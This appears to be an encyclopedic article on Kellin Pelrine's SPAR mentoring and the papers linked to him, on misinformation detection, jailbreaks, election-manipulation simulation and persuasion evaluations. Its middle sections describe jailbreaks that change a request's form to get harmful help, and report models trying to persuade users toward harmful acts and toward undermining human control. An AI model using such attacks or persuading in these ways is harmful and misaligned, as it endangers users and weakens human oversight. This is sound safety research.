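# Kellin Pelrine as a SPAR mentor and his influence on junior AI safety researchers

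## How a SPAR project is set up, and the projects Pelrine offered

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is a part-time, remote programme for people who want to start doing research on the risks of advanced AI. It runs in rounds of about three months, each named after its season and year. Researchers, called mentors, propose projects, pick their teams and supervise them. Applicants compete for places, and those accepted, called mentees, range from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. "Alignment" means making AI systems do what people intend, though the programme now also covers policy, security and, since 2026, biosecurity.

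Kellin Pelrine has been a SPAR mentor since the first round, in Spring 2023. He did his PhD in AI at McGill University and Mila, the Quebec AI institute, under Reihaneh Rabbany and Jean-François Godbout. The organisers of that first round listed him under FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety research institute. In an older biography, Pelrine called himself a research advisor there and listed misinformation, political polarisation and adversarial robustness among his research topics. He was later a research scientist at the institute, according to *Kellin Pelrine*, a profile by the funder Schmidt Sciences. He is now Head of Technology for FAR.AI's Frontier Safety Division and leads its technical work, according to FAR.AI's profile, also titled *Kellin Pelrine*. In a newer entry for Schmidt Sciences, he lists his main areas of work as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), persuasion,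 and the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

### Why students founded SPAR, and who has run it since

The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students, a student group, started SPAR for students who had finished an introductory AI safety course and had the technical skill to do research. University AI safety groups mostly offered the same introductory course, AI Safety Fundamentals, and had nothing as widespread for members who were ready to go further. Many groups had tried small research programmes but had run short of supervisors and organisers' time.

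The Berkeley students thought one shared programme could ease both shortages. Central organisers would handle administration for the mentors, and a pool of applicants from many universities would let mentors set high standards. The students borrowed the name and much of the material from a scheme at Stanford. They also set a lower bar for mentors than MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training programme that relied mostly on established researchers. They thought a graduate student with a project ready to go could supervise undergraduates well. Like other university groups, they aimed to produce researchers who would not otherwise have entered the field, and counting papers cannot show whether anyone has met that aim.

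One organiser of the first round had expected three to five projects, but twelve researchers offered to supervise. Preparation had begun only about a month before the semester, and one person did most of the work. The organisers had not applied for funding, so they could not promptly reimburse teams for computing.

Groups at Georgia Tech and Stanford then joined the Berkeley students. When Sett announced the Fall 2023 round, Sett was looking for undergraduates and junior graduate students. By summer 2024, according to *Announcing SPAR Summer 2024!* (2024), a small team outside the universities had taken over and was widening the programme beyond students. Kairos, an organisation that brings new people into AI safety work, has run SPAR since Spring 2025.

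| Round | Organisers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Berkeley students | 11 listed projects, 38 mentees |
| Fall 2023 | Groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford | 18 projects in the first of two waves |
| Spring 2025 | Kairos | 43 projects listed at the closing event |
| Fall 2025 | Kairos | 80 projects, 309 mentees in 55 countries |
| Spring 2026 | Kairos | 137 listed projects |

The Fall 2025 figures come from a notice by Kairos about its own work. In *SPAR Spring 2026*, the organisers put growth over Fall 2025 at about 50% and say they did not change the admission bar for mentors. Spring 2026 is the latest round documented, and in January 2026 Kairos did not expect another before the autumn.

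### From proposal to Demo Day

A SPAR round begins with mentor applications. According to SPAR's published timetable for mentees, mentors applied for Spring 2026 from 5 November to 5 December, and mentees applied from 17 December to 14 January. Research ran from 16 February to 16 May.

The mentor picks the topic, within limits. In its guide for Spring 2026 mentors, SPAR asks for projects that a team can do in three months, with each mentee working 5 to 20 hours a week. It also asks for a clear "theory of change", meaning an account of how the result would help prevent a catastrophe. Academics, senior graduate students and professionals at AI labs may propose anything in the programme's fields, while junior graduate students must stay close to what they already study. The easiest mistake is to propose too much, because a mentee on five hours a week works only about 65 hours over the round,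 less than two full working weeks, and many mentees have never done research before.

Mentors write their own application questions and name the skills they want. SPAR advertises the projects and handles the administration. In Fall 2025, the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. Well-known mentors and institutions usually attract more applicants.

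Mentors alone choose who joins their projects. In Spring 2025, SPAR let them see applications early in the application period and interview whenever they liked. A mentor who found nobody suitable could reject everyone and cancel the project. Because mentors have this freedom, applicants may have to interview or accept at short notice, and a strong candidate can miss out on a place for lacking one specific skill. Mentors also risk accepting too many people, since SPAR sets no firm upper limit on team size and only advises against taking on more people than the promised hours can serve.

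How much supervision those hours amount to varies enormously. In Fall 2023 SPAR's *For Mentors* required one hour a week and allowed an advisor, as the programme then called its mentors, to let the students manage the project among themselves. More recent guides put the usual range at 2 to 10 hours. For Spring 2025 the organisers expected:

- a weekly meeting of the whole team;
- a meeting with each mentee every week or two;
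- regular contact over a chat platform;
- some system for tracking who has to do what.

With seven mentees, the lower end of the range is not enough time for everything on that list. If the mentor meets each mentee for half an hour every two weeks and the whole team for an hour every week, meetings alone average two and three-quarter hours a week, before any time spent reading drafts or looking at code. Someone planning a project can calculate this before sending out offers, and applicants can ask the mentor about it.

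In Spring 2025, SPAR told mentees to expect no pay, and mentors were also unpaid, though some projects received money for computing. Projects in the Spring 2026 round could apply for grants of up to $30,000 for research expenses.

Written reports are the organisers' main way of noticing trouble, but the first round seems to have had none. The Berkeley students spent little time on the projects during the semester. They later admitted that this made it harder to see which projects were going off track, and said they wanted to be better informed and to help with corrections. SPAR's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* (2024) set a midterm report for 12 April, a final report for 31 May, and separate feedback reports at both points. The earliest projects of that round finished on 20 May, so a team on one of them that first reported a serious problem at midterm had just over five weeks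 to fix it. SPAR's *Build AI Safety Skills Through Mentorship* (2025) told applicants that the midterm and final reports were mandatory in Spring 2025. These reports still depend on teams being candid about their difficulties, and a mentor who meets the team every week should know about a problem long before the organisers do.

The round closes with Demo Day, an online conference where teams show posters and give short talks. SPAR held the Spring 2025 event on 11 May, six days before the round officially ended, and combined it with a career fair where AI safety organisations met participants (SPAR, 2025). Prizes for the best posters and talks totalled $7,000. Some teams probably presented unfinished work because of the early date.

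After that, a team may disband, but many carry on, and mentors sometimes invite mentees back for another project or hire them. SPAR tells prospective mentees that most projects lead to papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors. Much of the writing can happen after the three months end, so a paper's date doesn't reliably show which round its team came from. One of Pelrine's own projects is an example.

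### Pelrine's projects, round by round

Pelrine's Spring 2023 project was called "Detecting and Correcting for Misinformation in Large Datasets". The organisers named the supervisors but not the mentees in their write-up of the round. They also listed a paper from the project on detecting misinformation with GPT-4. A student workshop at a leading language-technology conference accepted the paper that year.

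The only source for the second project is the paper it produced, *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*. In it, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine, Ingebretsen and colleagues (2024) studied jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to give help its makers trained it to refuse. They thank "Berkeley SPAR" for connecting collaborators and for funding, but do not say which round they mean. Spring 2023 is unlikely because the first round had no funding. The name "Berkeley" fits the period up to Spring 2024, when university groups still ran the programme. One of the models they tested is a version of GPT-4o dated 13 May 2024, a week before the earliest Spring 2024 projects finished. The team most likely formed in Fall 2023 or Spring 2024 and kept working after the project's official end, but it could also have been a Summer 2024 team, starting on 14 June.

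The best view of how Pelrine divides up a project is in the same paper's author-contribution statement, which sets out what each author did. The three lead authors each had their own part. Ethan Kosak-Hine led the making of the dataset, Tom Gibbs led the writing and the analysis of the jailbreaks, and George Ingebretsen led the early exploration and the work on guardrails, which are separate checks meant to block harmful requests. A fourth author, Jason Zhang, led the experiments on NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for adding such checks to a model. Three others had explored attacks that use more than text, which helped frame the paper. Rabbany, Pelrine's doctoral supervisor, advised. Pelrine "supervised the project, providing guidance and feedback across all stages". Gibbs and colleagues don't say which of them came through SPAR, so they can't all be assumed to be his mentees.

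The evidence for Spring 2025 is much firmer. Pelrine offered a project called "Information Safety", and the Demo Day programme lists its seven mentees: Ardy Haroen, Luda Cohen, Kushal Dev, Sukanya Krishna, Hikaru Tsujimura, Jay Chooi and Toshali Goel. No other mentor working alone had a team that large. The median project had three mentees, and the only two bigger teams, of 17 and 24, had two mentors each. If each mentee worked 5 to 20 hours a week, the seven together worked 35 to 140. Even a mentor who gave the full ten hours a week would have had less than an hour and a half for each of them. A team of this size depends on people who can run their own part of the work, much as the jailbreak paper's lead authors did. Krishna was also on one of the two larger teams in the same round. SPAR allowed this and stepped in only when it noticed that someone had promised more than 30 hours a week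 in total.

These three are the only SPAR projects of Pelrine's on record, and he is not on SPAR's list of mentors for Spring 2026. There is no record of the skills he asked for in any of them, but the first organisers said that most projects in their round called for strong experience in deep learning or reinforcement learning, the main methods for training modern AI systems. SPAR was only one source of the people he worked with. In his older biography, Pelrine counted more than 40 collaborators on his teams, so a co-author on one of his papers may have come from McGill, Mila, FAR.AI or elsewhere.

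## Misinformation and information safety: from a student project to published tools

Pelrine's Spring 2023 SPAR project led to *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023), by Pelrine, Reksoprodjo and colleagues. A first version with five authors appeared in May. By October the paper had eight authors and a new dataset, and the team thanked Berkeley SPAR for helping to connect collaborators and start the project. They studied how well language models could tell true political statements from false ones, and whether a model could recognise the cases it had no way to judge. They focused on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

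The team split the work into parts that one person could do without waiting for the others. Meilina Reksoprodjo, at Eindhoven University of Technology, set up most of the models they compared with GPT-4. Caleb Gupta, at the University of Pennsylvania, built the fuzzy clustering methods, which group similar texts and let one text belong partly to several groups. Joel Christoph, at the European University Institute, helped design and test the instructions for GPT-4. All three also worked on the literature review. Anne Imouza and Camille Thibault, who were not authors on the May version, did most of the work on the dataset. Rabbany and Godbout advised. Pelrine led the project and worked on most parts of it, especially the foundational ideas, experimental design and analysis.

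Dividing a project like this protects newcomers, because the other parts can still succeed if one does poorly. In the May version, fuzzy clustering got about 60% of statements right, less than the best published result of 62%, but the team could still report GPT-4's 68%. The drawback is that Pelrine kept most of the decisions about what to study and how to test it, and new researchers need practice making those too. Pelrine and colleagues don't say which of them came through SPAR.

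### Statements that nobody can judge

For the May version, the team used LIAR, a standard collection of about 12,800 short statements that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. They asked GPT-4 to score the truth of each statement from 0 to 100 and to reply with only the number. GPT-4 gave no number for 69 of the 1,267 test statements. One team member read all 69 and concluded that nobody could have judged them from the text alone. Some, such as "On redistricting", were headlines with no claim in them. Others, such as "I said no to these big bank bailouts", depended on who was speaking.

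RoBERTa-large, an older model that the team had trained on LIAR, classified these statements and got 59% right. That is better than chance on questions that have no answer, so the model had probably learned quirks of how PolitiFact picks and rates statements. Such quirks could raise a detector's score on LIAR without making it better at detecting misinformation.

The team then built LIAR-New, a set of 1,957 PolitiFact statements newer than most of GPT-4's training data. Each has PolitiFact's truth rating and a label for whether a reader could judge the statement without more context.

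| Label | Meaning | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | The claim is clear, or the missing context makes little difference | "The earth is flat" | 927 |
| Hard | Important context is missing, but a reader might work it out | "Senator X is against the $15 million cut" | 581 |
| Impossible | Nobody could recover the context, or there is no claim | "The senator said the earth is flat" | 449 |

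The team needed two attempts to agree on these labels. In the first, Imouza and Thibault each sorted half the statements into Possible and Impossible, then each labelled 100 from the other's half. They disagreed on 72 of the 200. Their score on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.31. The team then added the middle category, brought in Yury Orlovskiy as a third annotator and had all three label everything. Even then, 342 statements, more than one in six, received both a Possible and an Impossible label. The three settled those by rereading and discussing them, and settled milder disagreements by majority vote. The labels are careful judgements, and another team would have labelled some statements differently.

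### What GPT-4 gained from an "unsure" option

The team tested GPT-4 on LIAR-New with and without the option to say it was unsure, leaving out 27 statements from September 2021. Without that option, it correctly classified 81.2% of the statements as true or false. With it, GPT-4 marked 906 statements as unsure and was right on 92.3% of the rest. The counts in this table are approximations calculated from those percentages.

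| | Must answer | May say "unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| Statements answered | 1,930 | 1,020 |
| Right | 1,570 | 945 |
| Wrong | 360 | 80 |

Wrong answers fell by about 280, or more than three quarters, but right answers also fell by about 620. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the use. A system that labels posts automatically should probably leave a post unlabeled when in doubt. But "unsure" is little help to someone who has asked about a particular claim, and GPT-4 gave that answer almost half the time.

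GPT-4 had some ability to pick the right statements to set aside. It declined to judge 306 of the 449 Impossible statements, or 68%, and about 40% of the others. But it still gave verdicts on around 140 statements the annotators thought nobody could judge, and declined 600 that a reader could have judged, or at least might have.

*Uncertainty Resolution in Misinformation Detection* (Orlovskiy, Thibault and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 85% of the statements in LIAR-New are false, so a program that called everything false would have beaten GPT-4's 81.2%. The later papers therefore mostly use macro F1, which scores the true and false statements separately and then averages the two scores.

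These results are from 2023, and newer models have long since overtaken the one tested, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current systems can do. But Pelrine's next three SPAR-linked papers on misinformation all used the dataset.

### The 2024 papers: asking the user and searching the web

All three papers acknowledge funding from Berkeley SPAR, and two also thank it for connecting the collaborators. SPAR's first round had no funding, so the two papers from January 2024 probably came out of the Fall 2023 round, although there is no record of Pelrine running a misinformation project then. *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation* (Rivera, Godbout et al., 2024) addresses a closely related question and had the same supervisors, but it acknowledges other funders and doesn't mention SPAR, so it doesn't belong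 with these three.

Orlovskiy, the third annotator on LIAR-New, led a study of how to assess statements that lack context. The team sorted the 1,030 Hard and Impossible statements by what was missing, such as the speaker, the place or the date. They used one copy of GPT-4 to pick the most important gap and generate a question about it. A second copy played the user and answered from PolitiFact's article, and the first copy then judged the statement again.

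This raised macro F1 from 72 to 85 when GPT-4 had the "unsure" option. However, the share of statements on which GPT-4 gave any verdict rose only from 17% to 23%, compared with 69% when it could read the whole article, so a single question recovered only a small part of the missing information. Nobody tested the method on real users; a language model that could see the fact-check answered the questions instead. Two authors rated a sample of the questions and thought a real user could answer 89% of them, compared with 51% when GPT-4 had no categories to work from.

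Tyler Vergho led the other January paper, *Comparing GPT-4 and Open-Source Language Models in Misinformation Mitigation* (Vergho, Godbout and colleagues, 2024), on finding a cheaper and more open substitute for GPT-4. The team found one in Zephyr, a small model that anyone could download. Zephyr scored 63 on LIAR-New, where GPT-4 scored 65 with a similar prompt, though it fell about ten points behind on long articles. More worryingly, they found that small changes to a prompt could greatly change the performance of GPT-3.5, which many misinformation researchers were using because it was cheap. One version scored 63.2 with one prompt and 54.5 with a near-paraphrase. Differences in prompt wording may therefore explain some published disagreements about whether language models can detect misinformation.

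The third paper, *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2024), led to a tool. The paper's method splits the work of checking a statement between two models. The main model, which has no internet access, reads the statement, identifies what information it needs and writes a search query. The second model searches the web and returns a summary without seeing the original statement. The main model can repeat this any number of times before it gives a verdict.

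On a sample of 588 statements from LIAR-New, searching raised the macro F1 of a January 2024 version of GPT-4 from 59 to 72. The team's headline gain of 20 points came from an older GPT-4 tested on only 100 statements, and the score with search had a margin of error of more than 14 points. The models might also have been looking up the answers, since LIAR-New comes from PolitiFact, the source they used most. When Tian and colleagues blocked the site, GPT-4's score with a different search engine fell from 70 to 67, still well above the 59 it scored without searching, so most of the benefit did not depend on finding the answers on PolitiFact.

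Searching made no difference on statements labelled Possible. When the speaker or the place was missing, searching made some models much worse, perhaps because they found facts about the wrong person or country. Orlovskiy and colleagues had proposed asking the user for this missing information, so the two methods could work together.

Pelrine's role had changed since 2023. He supervised all three papers, and other people led them. Jacob-Junqi Tian proposed the two-model design and built the core of the system. Orlovskiy and Vergho, who had each just led a paper, also worked on this larger one. Orlovskiy analysed the sources and the missing information, and Vergho ran two competing systems for comparison.

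Thibault later led a survey of the field's datasets. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* that existing datasets may contain statements nobody can judge and accidental patterns that give away the label, the same two faults the 2023 team had found in LIAR. Pelrine again supplied the foundational ideas, and the paper's acknowledgements don't mention SPAR.

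### Veracity, the fact-checking tool

*Veracity* (Curtis, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2025) turned the two-model method into an open-source application. A user pastes in a claim. The language model decides whether to search, reads any results and scores the claim's reliability from 0% (false) to 100% (true), with an explanation. The application also shows the sources, how credible they are, and whether it recommends sharing the claim, which it does only for scores above 60%. Users can rate each analysis from one to five stars. Journalists and professional fact-checkers can apply for a dashboard that groups the claims users submit.

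Curtis and colleagues present a working system, but they report no test of its accuracy or of whether it helps anyone. The best evidence that it works is the 2024 study of the underlying method, which used older models and a fixed set of political statements. No published evidence supports the 60% threshold, and a mistake there means encouraging someone to spread a false claim. The single score also has no separate category for claims that nobody can judge, so a middling score could mean mixed evidence or no usable evidence, though the written explanation may make clear which it is.

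Sukanya Krishna and Luda Cohen, both mentees on Pelrine's Spring 2025 team, are co-authors and give SPAR as an affiliation, which confirms the paper's link to the programme. The paper has no author-contribution statement, so their contributions are unknown. They probably joined a project that was already under way, because the team had looked up one of the paper's references by 2 February 2025. The three-month SPAR round, which had its Demo Day on 11 May, can only just have been starting then. ML Anthology, an online index of machine-learning papers, lists the paper under IJCAI 2025, a large international AI conference.

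### The physics study

Two more of the Spring 2025 mentees, Kushal Dev and Toshali Goel, co-authored *From Intuition to Understanding* (Weijers, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study on a different kind of false belief, misconceptions about physics. Many physics students keep wrong ideas about force and motion through weeks of teaching. Other researchers had recently weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by having them talk to an AI, and the study tested a similar approach on physics misconceptions.

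The researchers ran a randomised trial with 165 students in an introductory university course. Everyone took a 30-question test on Newtonian mechanics. Half the students then spent up to 40 minutes discussing their wrong answers with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with three exchanges for each question. The control group talked to the same model about the history of physics. Finally, everyone took the Force Concept Inventory, a standard test in which the wrong options match common misconceptions. The researchers excluded students who failed an attention check or rushed the final test, which left 141.

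| Average score | First test | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed their mistakes | 50.7% | 73.2% |
| Discussed physics history | 51.5% | 62.7% |

Students who went over their mistakes with an AI scored 10.5 points higher on the final test than those who spent the time on something irrelevant, a large difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). They took the test straight afterwards, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted. Comparing the AI with a textbook or a human tutor would be a harder test.

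The study's more unusual claim is that an AI can teach well without being reliable. The researchers told students to treat GPT-4o as a fallible peer that could get up to 40% of questions wrong. Six physics graduate students later read all 822 conversations and found a definite error in nearly a fifth of them. Yet students did about equally well on the matching final question regardless of how well the AI had explained the idea. Weijers and colleagues take this as early evidence that thinking a problem through in conversation matters more than a correct explanation.

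Two details of the design weaken that claim. The 40% comes from a test in which GPT-4o answered the questions by itself, but during the conversations with students, the researchers' prompt gave it the correct option. The trial also had no group for whom the researchers introduced the same AI as an expert, so it can't show whether calling the AI a peer made any difference.

The project almost certainly began before Dev and Goel's SPAR round. The team thanks "Berkeley SPAR" for connecting collaborators to start it, and that older name suggests an earlier round. The trial took place about two months into a semester and used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The paper came out in April 2025, so the trial most likely took place in autumn 2024. The Spring 2025 round did not start until about February.

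The author-contribution statement fits this timing. Ruben Weijers led the engineering and AI work, Denton Wu wrote the new physics test, and Hannah Betts proposed measuring learning with this kind of test. Pelrine directed the project and contributed foundational ideas, including the peer framing. Dev and Goel "provided input and helped with writing".

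## Jailbreaks, robustness and persuasion: how the later projects developed

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, the August 2024 paper on jailbreaks, found that a model could respond differently to the same content depending on whether it came in one message or several. The same team then wrote a second, more ambitious paper, which treats this as one case of a general weakness and proposes a defence.

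The first paper gives a fair idea of how much testing a new team can do. The researchers had 4,136 harmful test prompts but only enough time and money to try 382, spread over eight models. They ran each prompt once and labelled the responses by hand. They warn that chance could explain some of the differences they found, though they doubt it explains all of them. The project grew out of Sean Ahn's idea of using a language model to judge incoming requests, but it later changed direction. Ahn is named in the acknowledgements, not as an author.

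All nine authors returned for the second paper, *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, published in April 2025. Tia Nasir joined them to help with analysis and charts. The role of Julius Broomfield, at Georgia Tech, changed the most. In 2024 Broomfield was one of three people exploring inputs that use more than text. Eight months later Broomfield was first author. Broomfield had led that side of the experiments and the writing, and had proposed and tested the new defence. The description of Pelrine's role as supervisor hardly changed.

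In the second paper, the team again thanks Berkeley SPAR without saying who was a mentee. Broomfield, Ingebretsen and Zhang were at Georgia Tech, UC Berkeley and Stanford, whose student groups ran SPAR at about the time the team formed. They may have joined through SPAR, but this overlap doesn't show that any of them did.

### When the form of a request changes the answer

Nobody had found a general fix for jailbreaks, so Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, looked for a smaller problem that researchers might solve. They chose cases where a model refuses a harmful request in one form but helps with the same request in another, such as a different language, a different number of messages, or an image instead of text. A system has structural safety generalization if a safe response to one input guarantees a safe response to any input with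 the same meaning.

The formal definition starts with a matching, M, that pairs each input in one set with exactly one input in another. M is "structural" if the two inputs in every pair, x and y, have the same meaning and I(x) = I(y), where I classifies each input as safe or unsafe. A system is "M-link safe" if a safe response to either input in a pair guarantees a safe response to the other. A defence solves the problem for a class of matchings, such as translations between languages, if it makes the system M-link safe for every M in that class.

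This definition requires only consistency, which isn't enough for safety. A model that refuses everything meets it, and so does a model that helps with every harmful request, because it never gives the safe response that the guarantee starts from. The definition is therefore most useful for a model that already behaves well on requests in their usual form, and any defence built on it also needs testing on harmless requests.

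"Any input with the same meaning" still covers an enormous range, so the team set four criteria for which failures to study:

- **Same meaning.** Only the form differs, so a change in the response must come from the form. This leaves out jailbreaks that work by changing what the user asks for.
- **Explainability.** A person can understand what changed. Tiny alterations to the pixels of an image can fool a classifier, but people can't easily describe them, which makes them harder to learn from.
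- **Transfer between models.** The failure appears in several models. Researchers can then study it cheaply on a small one, and a fix would help more widely.
- **Transfer between goals.** The same change of form works for many different harmful requests, with no tailoring to each.

The team's own examples meet the third criterion only loosely. With one form of input, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave some harmful help on 67% of requests, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 1%. A fix developed on one model might therefore be much less effective on another.

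The evidence has improved since 2024, but unevenly. For inputs with images, the team used language models to generate 500 harmful requests and put them into up to 13 forms. It ran the main tests three times on six models, using an automated grader. But the main averages comparing one message with several are identical to those in the first paper, so they presumably still come from the 382 hand-labelled tests.

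### A guardrail that rewrites the request

The proposed defence rests on the observation that models tend to be safest when a request arrives as plain English text, a form that is common in their safety training. It has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the incoming request as a plain English instruction, without answering it.
2. The model being protected responds to the rewritten version.
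3. If that response is a refusal, the user receives the refusal.
4. Otherwise, the protected model answers the original request.

The rewritten version is only a check, so someone with a harmless request still gets an answer to what they actually wrote. This takes extra computing, since a harmless request requires three model responses instead of one, plus a way to detect refusals. Broomfield and colleagues also recommend that the rewriting model be at least as capable as the one it protects, because it can't expose a harmful request that it fails to interpret correctly.

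They tested the guardrail on GPT-4o, which did both jobs, using the two forms of input that had most often led it to give harmful help. They compared the guardrail with NeMo Guardrails, the toolkit Zhang had tested for the first paper.

| | Harmful requests that got help | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with the rewriting guardrail | 6% | 17% |
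| The rewriting check by itself | 14% | 6% |

The two guardrails stopped harmful requests about equally well, but NeMo refused far more harmless ones. The last row, which shows the check by itself, helps explain the rewriting guardrail's result. The check missed some harmful requests, and GPT-4o then refused many of those when it saw the original. GPT-4o also refused some harmless requests that the check had let through. The team read the check's own apparent wrongful refusals and found that most were mistakes by the automated grader.

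The harmless set had only 90 requests, each in two forms, so the rise from 13% to 17% amounts to about seven extra refusals. With so few, the true increase could be somewhat larger or close to zero. The gap between the rewriting guardrail and NeMo is much too large to be explained by the small sample.

A bigger uncertainty is how well the guardrail would work against an attacker who knew about the rewriting step and tried to make the rewritten version look innocent. The comparison doesn't measure this, because the team chose test inputs that had worked against GPT-4o without the guardrail. Broomfield and colleagues call the guardrail a prototype that needs further experiments before practical use.

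### A simulated election

Gibbs and Kosak-Hine also worked on *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues, 2024), which simulated an electorate on a social network because testing manipulation on real voters would be unethical and impractical. The team used Concordia, a software library in which language models play characters with memories, personalities and goals. They connected it to a working server for Mastodon, an open-source social network, where the characters could post, reply and follow one another. Every simulated half hour, each character answered questions about how they would vote and how much they liked each candidate.

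As a demonstration, the team staged a mayoral election in a fictional town between Bill, who promised tax breaks and jobs, and Bradley, who promised environmental regulation and social programmes. GPT-4o-mini played the residents for a simulated day. The team ran three versions of the election, each with both 20 and 100 characters.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| No interference | Bradley started ahead, then lost the advantage |
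| Voters care about a stable job and not the environment | Bill led throughout |
| One character spreads disinformation for Bill | With 20 characters, Bradley's lead faded within about two and a half simulated hours; with 100, the vote went much as it did without interference |

Puelma Touzel and colleagues suggest that the larger population diluted the manipulator's influence. That is plausible, since the manipulator made up 5% of a town of 20 but only 1% of a town of 100. But they appear to have run each version just once at each size, and Bradley lost the advantage even when nobody was manipulating the voters. One early swing among 20 characters could easily be chance. They also set the manipulator to use the network more often than the other characters, so disinformation was not the only difference.

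The project made such experiments cheap and fast enough to repeat. A simulated day with 20 characters cost about $10 and took under two and a half hours, down from more than eight. The characters may still differ from real voters, and the team suspects that Bradley's early lead came from a left-leaning bias in the language model.

SPAR was only partly involved in this project. The team thanks both Berkeley SPAR and another organisation, Axiom Futures, for connecting collaborators. Axiom Futures funded Sneheel Sarangi and Gayatri Krishnakumar, who did much of the work to get the simulations running. Gibbs and Kosak-Hine had a much smaller role than on the jailbreak papers and, with Andreea Musulan, helped review earlier research and understand the threats. The two had listed no affiliation in August 2024, but both listed Mila on this paper in October. Pelrine managed the project throughout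 and supplied its central argument, that research on manipulation had reached limits which only simulation could overcome.

### FAR.AI's Attempt to Persuade Eval

The main persuasion research that followed was FAR.AI work by the institute's own researchers and outside professors. Most earlier studies had measured whether a model succeeds in changing people's minds. Researchers can't ethically test that on real people with topics like terrorism, and a language model playing the target is a poor guide to how a person would react. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a model will try to persuade when told to, which is easier to observe.

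Their Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial views, conspiracy theories, proposals that would undermine human control, and acts that almost everyone would agree are harmful. GPT-4o plays a user who starts with little or no belief in the statement, at most 20 out of 100. The researchers instruct the tested model to persuade the user, and the two talk for three rounds. GPT-4o also judges whether each message was an attempt to persuade, and another model checks for refusals.

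All the models argued for the harmless statements, but they differed greatly on the clearly harmful acts. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet refused almost every time, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in about 30% of cases, and GPT-4o tried on 59 of the 100 topics. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for direct help with the same 100 acts, it refused every request. Its training to refuse to help with a crime had not carried over to persuading someone else to commit one. This resembles the failures that Broomfield and colleagues studied, but it falls outside their definition because the two requests have different meanings.

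The reliability of the exact percentages depends on the automated judge, GPT-4o. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages, and GPT-4o's labels matched their majority view 84% of the time. On the clearly harmful topics the match was only 77%, even though the three researchers agreed with one another more there than overall. The sample deliberately included many unusual cases and left out plain refusals, so the judge is probably more accurate on ordinary messages. Small differences between models still mean little, but the contrast between GPT-4o's 59 attempts and its complete refusal to help directly is far too large for judging errors to explain.

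Matthew Kowal, the first author, is the best-documented junior researcher on Pelrine's FAR.AI projects. FAR.AI's profile, *Matthew Kowal*, describes him as a research resident and a PhD candidate at York University in Toronto, with a thesis on interpreting models that process video. He was therefore an experienced researcher moving into a new subject. Pelrine's name comes last on the paper, the usual place for a senior supervisor, but the profile doesn't list a supervisor for the residency. A later version of the profile gives Kowal's title as Member of Technical Staff and lists TamperBench among his publications. TamperBench is a FAR.AI framework for testing whether a model's safeguards survive further training and other tampering.

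Jasper Timm, the second author, is a Member of Technical Staff, according to Timm's FAR.AI profile. Timm had previously led a team of software developers and written about AI persuasion with other colleagues. FAR.AI's staff page, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, lists five of the other authors, all professors, as outside collaborators.

### What changed by February 2026

The team shared its findings with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In an August 2025 summary, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, they report that Google quickly started work on the problem and that the newest version of Gemini 2.5 was at least 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics.

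The improvement didn't last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts on the clearly harmful topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate rose and fell sharply across a year of Gemini Pro releases, with no overall trend, so it is difficult to credit the disclosure with the earlier drop, although the timing fits.

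Gemini 3 Pro's result also depended heavily on a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. It attempted persuasion on about 90% of the harmful topics at the low setting and about 25% at the high one, while the other two models stayed near zero at both. Comparisons that use APE should therefore report the reasoning setting alongside the score. Softening the researchers' instructions to Gemini only lowered its rate to 75%. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these numbers are mainly useful as a warning that a safeguard can disappear from one release to the next.

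Even the better models refused only 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control. Such arguments can persuade people. A January 2026 study, also co-authored by Kowal, found that GPT-4o was as effective at strengthening people's belief in conspiracies as at weakening it.

Because FAR.AI published the code, people who have never worked with Pelrine can also learn from the project. On BlueDot Impact's blog, a participant in its five-week AI safety projects course describes reproducing the APE study under a different mentor. The participant had first picked another paper, but it didn't give enough detail to replicate.

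### Persuasion without an instruction

APE measures whether a model follows an instruction to persuade, so it can't show whether the model would start persuading people without one. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) removed the instruction but kept the same topics and doubtful simulated user. They studied one small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and altered it in two ways.

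The first was steering, which means adding a pattern associated with a trait to the model's internal activity while it runs. The team tried patterns for malice, flattery and making things up, as well as one taken from examples of persuasion. None reliably made the model try to persuade more often, and none led to any attempts on the clearly harmful topics.

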